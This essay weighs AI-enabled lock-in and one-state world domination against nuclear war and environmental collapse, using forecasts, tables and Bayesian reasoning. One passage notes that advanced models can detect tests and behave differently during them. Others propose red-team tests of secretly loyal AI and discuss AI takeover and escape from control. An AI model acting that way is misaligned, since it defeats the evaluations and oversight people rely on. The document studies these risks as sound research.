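The argument for lock-in was rather thin at first. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much more detailed case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They concluded that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

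Their argument starts from the fact that people can copy digital information almost perfectly. A regime could store its goals, or the AI systems that hold them, in many places. If one AI system seemed to be changing its aims, others could compare it with the stored copies and restore it. These systems could run the police, the army and the economy, so the regime wouldn't depend on the loyalty of human officials. The regime would also need to be able to defeat any outside rival.

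Suppose a dictatorship changes leaders every 20 years, and each new leader has a 10% chance of being a reformer. Its chance of getting through 1,000 years without a reformer is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 200. If better screening of successors cut the chance of a reformer to 1%, the regime would have a 60% chance of lasting that long. A permanent AI ruler would avoid this risk entirely, because there would be no successions.

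Copying errors would be easy to control. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of its goals, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of developing a particular error between checks. If the regime always goes with the majority, the chance that it accepts the error at a given check is about one in 80 million.

### What could still bring it down

Keeping a text unchanged is easier than keeping its meaning unchanged. The US Constitution has guaranteed "equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court decided in 1896 that this allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that it forbade segregation in schools. Finnveden and his co-authors could reply that a regime would also preserve the interpreter by keeping exact copies of the AI. But an AI that never changed might make bad mistakes in a world its designers hadn't foreseen, while one that kept learning might start to interpret its goals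 differently. A regime would have to accept one of these risks or find a way to let its AI learn facts without changing its values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hanson points out that an organisation's values can change even if it never dies. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it changes and tends to decay. This is good evidence against assuming that AI would be stable by default. It is weaker evidence that a regime that worked hard to prevent change would fail, since few firms or cities have ever tried to freeze their values completely.

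The rulers might also turn on each other. Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus agreed to share control of Rome in about 60 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war 11 years later. A committee that controlled a superintelligence could split in the same way before it agreed on what to lock in. AI copies with identical goals would have less to fight about, though copies in charge of different regions would learn different things and might disagree about what to do.

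*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that people who fear lock-in underestimate markets and democracy. Marx saw wealth concentrating in the nineteenth century and predicted a crisis, but wages rose and political power spread. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, but their companies' successors don't dominate either industry worldwide today. If an owner hoards a resource, other people have a reason to invent substitutes. These are good reasons to doubt that an early economic lead would last forever in a liberal society. But the American government had the power to break up Rockefeller's company, and nobody would have that power over a government that controlled the world. Such a government might also not need to trade with anyone if its robots did all the work.

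An unforeseen event might also end the regime, such as a new disease or a discovery by a hidden group of scientists. If the chance of this were one in 1,000 every year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the annual risk to about one in 1.4 million. A regime that never falls is therefore much less plausible than one that lasts for centuries, but several centuries would be long enough to ruin billions of lives.

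### The case for a single ruler

Some people have thought one dominant power would be better than many rivals with nuclear weapons. In "The Future of Mankind", in *Unpopular Essays* (1950), Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the twentieth century humanity would die out, fall back into barbarism after a terrible war, or be united under a single government that controlled all the major weapons. He preferred the third, under American leadership if necessary, because he thought the United States allowed more freedom of thought than the Soviet Union.

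None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000, so he was wrong that rival nuclear powers could not survive that long. He may still be right that they can't survive forever. Bostrom makes a broader case for a singleton, arguing that it could stop arms races, keep dangerous technology away from terrorists and make every country cut its emissions. A good singleton might therefore reduce the risks of both nuclear war and environmental collapse.

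Political unity doesn't always bring peace, though. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war within the Chinese empire from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people. AI surveillance and robot police might prevent civil wars, but the same tools would let a bad government crush all resistance.

Unchecked rulers also have a terrible record. Caplan says the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, including about 30 million in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. He also says such governments are bad at noticing disasters, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan grants that totalitarian governments can respond very effectively once they take a danger seriously, so a dictatorship might be good at cutting emissions if it decided to.

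A ruler with superintelligence might have less reason to be cruel, because it could afford to be generous. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces now. But the ruler would also have less reason to treat people well. Past rulers needed healthy workers and willing soldiers, and robots could replace both. People's welfare would then depend entirely on what the ruler wanted.

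Caplan reports that Bostrom suggested a democratic world government might protect the world from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that it could later decay into tyranny, and that no free country would remain to help. Hanson has a similar worry about global bodies with the power to limit competition between countries, since they might cause the lock-in they were meant to prevent. This objection is strong against world government but weak against narrower agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has inspected nuclear sites for decades and shows no sign of becoming a world government.

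### How values change the ranking

Caplan seems to have ranked the dangers by deaths in the near future. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, even though his chapter was about totalitarianism. He was comparing the threats to "my life or yours" with the danger of air travel, which is a very different standard from what might happen over the next thousand years.

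One way to compare deaths with lost freedom is to ask how much of life's value a tyranny would take away. The table assumes that eight billion people live under the tyranny at any one time and that each person who dies in a disaster loses 40 years of life. The two wars come from the famine study by Lili Xia's team, and the collapse is the smallest that *Climate Endgame* would count as a global catastrophe.

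| Disaster | Deaths | Equally bad tyranny if it takes 5% of life's value | If it takes 20% | If it takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with 16 million tonnes of soot | 1 billion | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| Environmental collapse that kills a quarter of humanity | 2 billion | 200 years | 50 years | 20 years |
| Nuclear war with 150 million tonnes of soot | 5.7 billion | 570 years | 140 years | 57 years |

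A world tyranny that lasted roughly 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Union, would have to take away more than about 40% of life's value to be worse than the biggest nuclear war, and more than about 7% to be worse than the smaller one. The table leaves out how likely each outcome is and the children the dead would have had.

People who care more about freedom would choose higher percentages. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even someone kind, so on his view a benevolent world dictator would still do great harm. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Most people who lived under Stalin and Mao still wanted to live and raise children, which is evidence against this, though a future tyranny could be worse.

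Permanence matters far more if future generations are given equal weight. Suppose humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years. If a takeover had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that took away 20% of life's value, the expected loss would equal 2,000 years of everyone's lives. The deaths in the biggest nuclear war would equal a loss of about 28 years. But if the war also had a 0.2% chance of causing extinction soon afterwards, that would add 2,000 years. Whether takeover or nuclear war ranked as worse would then depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

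A fairly mild takeover could still be an existential catastrophe if the new rulers held back all progress forever. Caplan thinks a world dictatorship could well choose to stagnate, because banning all change is easier than working out which changes are safe.

Environmental collapse ranks higher for people who mainly care about the next few centuries, since the world will stay warm for that long even if civilisation survives. It also ranks higher for people who value other species for their own sake. Unlike the other kinds of domination, a takeover by uncontrolled AI could rank first by every measure. If it killed everyone, it would cause more deaths than any nuclear war and leave no future generations.

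### Testing for lock-in before it happens

Researchers can test some of what permanence would require. They could give an AI model a harmless goal, let it train a successor, and repeat this for many generations while changing the tasks. If the goal always drifted, a regime would find it hard to lock in its values. If the goal survived 50 generations, the argument of Finnveden and his co-authors would look much stronger. Such tests have limits, because advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, as Rendall and colleagues note.

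Researchers could also study secret loyalties by having one team hide a loyalty in a model and another try to find it. If the second team regularly found it, a coup that relied on secretly loyal AI would be less likely, although a real plotter might hide the loyalty better.

Dictatorships that already use AI surveillance will provide some evidence when their leaders die. If reformers still come to power, that will support Caplan's view that surveillance does little to solve the problem of succession. But even a long series of hardliners would be only weak evidence about a world government, because these countries still have rivals.

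The most useful warning sign may be a drop in the number of people a government needs to use force. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, points out that no totalitarian state has come close to gaining lasting control of the world. One obstacle to such control is that a government needs many people to fight for it. If a handful of people could command an army of drones, that obstacle would be gone even before the army conquered anyone.

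## How the three risks can be put on one scale

Ranking the three dangers requires considering both how likely each one is and how bad it would be. The evidence about likelihood is much better for some than for others.

### What kind of evidence each risk has

Environmental risk has the most evidence. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores record how the planet has changed, and scientists can test climate models against past temperatures. The evidence is weaker on how people would respond. Nobody can measure how many failed harvests a government could survive, and there has never been a global collapse to learn from.

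Researchers who study nuclear war can count warheads, and they know what the weapons do from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and about 2,000 test explosions. They also have a record of close calls. But whether a crisis becomes a nuclear war depends on a few people making decisions under extreme pressure. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in which only one side had them.

No country has ever dominated the world through AI, so the evidence consists of models such as Sytsma's, analogies such as the Gulf War, and early indicators such as the lag between American and Chinese AI. A model can show only what follows from its assumptions. The indicators are real measurements, but they cover the early steps of the argument and give little information about whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

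*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security, compares these dangers and several others. The team found little empirical evidence about AI risk and little rigorous modelling of it. They thought researchers understood the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, but the indirect effects less well. On climate change, they trusted temperature forecasts more for the near future than for later decades.

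The team chose not to base the comparison mainly on probabilities. They thought single numbers would hide too much, because the dangers arise in such different ways, and that nobody could have much confidence in a probability for something as new as AI risk. They added that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the danger is unlikely.

This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but governments still have to divide money and attention between the three risks. A government that spends nothing on one of them is acting as if its probability were close to zero. It is better to state a rough estimate than to leave it unstated, because people can then criticise it.

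### What survival so far can prove

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived. Humanity's survival so far is therefore not good evidence that extinction is unlikely.

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković used a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose a natural disaster had a probability P of striking while humans were evolving, and our ancestors had a probability Q of surviving it. The chance that people alive today would find the disaster in their past is then PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

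If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the disaster strikes 50 out of 100 planets like Earth. People survive on five of those and on the 50 that the disaster misses, so only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the disaster in their history. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it more than fivefold. If the disaster always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have any record of one.

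*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate how likely disasters that leave no observers are. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could be alive to see.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias estimates from the historical record. An example from the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why survival can be informative. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

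The same reasoning applies to planets. Someone might think it equally likely that the risk of extinction in some past period was 50% or zero. If 100 planets had faced the 50% risk and another 100 had faced none, people would survive on about 50 of the first group and all 100 of the second. A survivor should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that their own planet faced the 50% risk from one in two to one in three.

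In an online discussion of Thomas's paper that Rose (2024) started, a reader called Trammell used examples like this. Trammell accepts that past frequency is a bad guide to something that has never happened, but says this applies to any such event. If it hasn't rained since someone moved to a town, they shouldn't conclude that the chance of rain is zero. They should start with a reasonable guess and lower it as the dry spell continues. Lukas Finnveden replied that a shadow could remain under one theory of how people should reason about their place among all observers. The difference was small in his two-planet example, where a survivor would put the chance of high risk at 38.5% under that theory and 35.7% under its main rival.

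A long record of survival can also be informative, even if there is some bias. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the annual risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

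They then considered the bias that would arise if only lucky species lived long enough to study their own past. If the risk had been very high, the few survivors would mostly be species that had learned to do science unusually quickly, so they would look back on a short history, not a long one like ours. In their main model of this bias, the upper limits changed by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe only if intelligence needed an almost fixed and very long time to develop, which they considered implausible.

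These results give little reassurance about the three dangers. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues stress that their limits don't cover nuclear war or man-made climate change, because our ancestors faced neither. The shadow also matters little for these dangers, because most people who study nuclear war think it would leave survivors, and a world under one country's control would still have people in it. The main weakness of the nuclear record is that it covers only 77 years. There is no record for AI domination, because nobody has had the technology to attempt it.

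### What one observation should change

Even without a record, people can revise their beliefs about AI consistently by using Bayes' rule, the standard method. They start with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiply them by how many times as likely a new observation is under the first as under the second.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a lead in AI compounds and a 50% chance that rivals catch up. American and Chinese companies then let a trusted evaluator test their unreleased models, and the tests show that the Chinese lag has grown from four months to eight in a year. Suppose this result had a 60% chance of occurring if leads compound and a 20% chance if rivals catch up. It is three times as likely if leads compound, so the odds of compounding rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

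The result depends on the person's starting estimate. The same observation would move a sceptic from 10% to 25% and a believer from 90% to 96%, so they would still disagree strongly.

The first person could return to 50% after an equally strong observation in the other direction, such as the lag shrinking back to four months, or after discovering a flaw in the measurement. For example, if the Chinese companies had hidden their best models from the evaluator, the apparent growth in the lag might be about as likely under either hypothesis, in which case it should not change anyone's estimate.

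Two observations of this strength would raise the probability from 50% to 90%, but only if they were independent. Two rankings that use the same tests of the same models are close to one observation, so people who count them as two will become too confident.

Changing the estimate for one step also has a limited effect on the conclusion. In the earlier six-step example with a moderate speed-up in research, if the chance that the lead grows or lasts rises from 50% to 75%, the chance of domination rises only from about 5% to 7%.

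### Published estimates of the risks

Ord published one of the best-known comparisons in his 2020 book. He gave his best guess at the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and put the total risk from all causes at one in six.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the views of many more people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in groups and could then revise them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

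The institute later studied nuclear war separately. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045.

The table also includes a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites. The tournament and survey figures are medians. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

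| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | – | 2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | – | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | – | 0.4% |
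| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | – | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | – | – | 5% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | – | – |
| Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | – | – |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear war this century; warming above 4°C | Negligible to over 80% | Under 1% | No figure |

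Most of these figures can't be compared directly. Ten million deaths would be about an eightieth of the number that would count as a global catastrophe. The RAND figure for climate change is the chance of reaching a certain temperature rather than the chance of a collapse, and the team's wide range for nuclear war comes from other people's estimates.

The tournament is the best source for comparing nuclear war with AI, because participants used the same definitions and dates for both. Its superforecasters thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, so their ranking depends on which outcome matters more. The experts ranked AI first on both measures.

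Small differences between the figures mean little. Williams's team reported that experts put the risk of a nuclear war that killed 10 million people at 5%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the total would reach about 17% by 2100, the end of the period covered by the tournament's forecasts. The tournament's experts gave 8% for a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The two estimates are consistent if about half of the wars that kill 10 million people go on to kill 800 million.

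The superforecasters' figures don't fit together as well. Their 1% would grow to just under 4%, which is about what the tournament's superforecasters gave for the much deadlier war. Both figures could be right only if almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people also killed 800 million. The two groups included different people, and the tournament ended in October 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

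### How Ord's views have changed

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. He thought some changes in AI had raised its risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new figures, because the original estimates were only rough and none had changed much.

Toby Ord lowered his view of climate risk partly because the highest emissions scenario now looked unrealistic and partly because scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much the planet would warm. The first change came at least partly from people cutting emissions, while the second showed that the risk had never been as high as he feared. Some readers of *The Precipice Revisited* thought "mixed" described the climate news more fairly, given the record heat since then.

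He raised his estimate of nuclear risk partly because of the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, which has since expired. His original estimate was low because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, though larger arsenals could change that.

On AI, he worried about the race between big technology companies but was encouraged that governments were taking the danger seriously. He also thought language models might be safer than earlier systems because they weren't inherently agents that pursued goals. That reason is weaker now that companies have turned language models into agents.

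### The missing forecast of domination by a state

The figures in the AI column are mostly for outcomes other than one country dominating the world. Ord's 10% is for AI that escapes human control. The tournament's forecasters predicted deaths, but a country could take over the world without killing many people. The AI researchers judged whether AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, with extinction as the example.

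The most frequently quoted warnings also give no separate figure for a takeover by a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thought there was a 20% chance that AI would turn out catastrophic, and Amodei, who estimated a 10 to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Either estimate might include such a takeover.

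*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, from the Global Challenges Foundation, has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids, but none on one state using AI to rule the others. In his book, Ord estimates about 2% for a mixed group of other human-made risks, without a separate figure for a dystopia that one state might impose.

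The closest published estimate is probably Caplan's from 2008. He gave a 5% overall chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. If the risk were spread evenly, that would be about 0.5% per century. But Caplan considered every route to world tyranny, not just AI, and he left out milder or shorter domination. He was also writing long before today's AI.

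Using the figures for loss of control instead would be a mistake, because a country no longer dominates anyone if its own superintelligence takes power from it. Faster AI progress could raise both risks, but a forecaster who thinks superintelligence will probably be uncontrollable should give a high figure for extinction and a lower one for lasting rule by a state, while someone who thinks it will be easy to control might do the opposite.

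Forecasting organisations could fill this gap by asking, for example, how likely it is that by 2050 one government will be able to disarm any other without suffering a nuclear attack in return. They could also ask whether that government would then rule the others for at least 20 years. Asking the two questions separately would show whether forecasters disagreed about the technology or the politics.

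### How good the forecasters are

The tournament's superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk from AI than its experts did, and the discussions didn't close the gap, so it matters a lot which group has the better record on AI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

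For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

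Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their biggest mistake was underestimating progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or national output so far.

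Todd's evidence is a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to reject their views on what would happen next. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, based on a 50% chance that very advanced AI arrives by 2100 and a 4% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. If the forecaster became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100, the estimate would rise only to 4%. A bigger increase would need a separate reason, such as society having less time to prepare.

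The experts may themselves be biased, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend their careers studying its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more willing to learn about it. Even well-known researchers disagree widely, with estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI ranging from practically zero to 99%.

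Nobody has a long record of predicting global catastrophes. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly notes that the longer-range questions in a test comparing human and AI forecasters have not yet been resolved. The nuclear forecasts of Williams's team have barely begun to be tested, and reaching 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe would be consistent with a forecast of either 1% or 5%.

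### When one danger causes another

Adding the probabilities of the three dangers would count some futures twice. Suppose that out of 100 equally likely futures, ten include a serious bid by one country for world domination and ten include a nuclear war. Five include both, because a rival starts the war to stop the bid. The two risks add up to 20%, but only 15% of the futures include at least one of them. In general, the chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the chance that both happen.

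The overlap also affects how much good it would do to prevent each one.

| What changes | Futures with a bid | Futures with nuclear war | Futures with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Nobody makes a bid | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody starts a nuclear war for any other reason | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Rivals never start a war to stop a bid | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Preventing the bids removes ten of the 15 bad futures, because it also prevents the wars they cause, so the two risks are less equal than they first looked. Persuading rivals not to start a war prevents five nuclear wars but leaves all ten bids, and some bids that a war would have ended might now succeed. A measure that reduces one danger can therefore increase another.

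Willis's team lists the ways AI could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among AI's most serious consequences. Kemp's team fears that environmental damage could also contribute to a nuclear war. If a drought led two nuclear-armed countries to fight, one researcher might count the deaths under climate change and another under nuclear war. Either choice could be reasonable, but adding the two researchers' totals would count the same deaths twice.

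The risks can also share a cause. Distrust between the United States and China makes an arms race more likely, leads both countries to rush their AI projects, and makes it harder for them to agree on cutting emissions. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then understate the chance of two disasters happening together.

Ord therefore also considers "risk factors", which may do little existential harm directly but make other dangers worse. He estimated that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war. His figure for nuclear war therefore understates how much he thinks peace between the great powers would reduce existential risk.

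Some of the links reduce risk. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories could delay any country's attempt to dominate others through AI. Strong nuclear deterrents make domination harder, but they also make war much more destructive if deterrence fails.

### Why the largest risk may not be the best one to work on

The size of a risk shows how much removing it completely would help, but that usually isn't possible. Someone deciding where to spend money or time needs to know how much difference a little more effort would make.

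Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and spending another $100 million would cut that chance by a thousandth of its size. A second disaster has only a 1% chance, but the same spending would cut that chance by a fiftieth. The money would reduce the first chance by 0.01 percentage points and the second by 0.02, so if the two disasters were equally bad, it would do twice as much good spent on the less likely one.

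Extra money often achieves more in a field that has little of it. Ord points out that the MacArthur Foundation once provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and that experts had to leave the field after it stopped. Some of the most useful work may therefore have lost its funding, and new donors could revive that work without discovering anything new. But a field can also be short of money because donors have looked at it and found few good ways to help.

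The remedies differ too. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list options at every stage, from reducing arsenals before a war to stockpiling food for afterwards. For AI, they suggest ways to prevent or interrupt a disaster but none for recovering from one, because the form it would take is so uncertain. The lack of recovery options makes early work on AI more important, but the uncertainty makes it harder to know which early work would help.

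How soon countries must act on a risk can matter as much as the size of the risk. A treaty that limits AI would be of little use after one country had gained control, so the chance to negotiate one could disappear within a few years. Cutting emissions will still be worthwhile in 20 years, but the carbon dioxide from every year of delay will stay in the air for centuries.

A measure that reduces several risks at once may be more valuable than its effect on any one of them suggests. In its account of the nuclear study, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* says respondents thought a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis was the most promising way to reduce nuclear risk. They considered it more useful than promising not to use nuclear weapons first or ending the American president's power to order a launch alone. Governments could use the same system for AI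 incidents.
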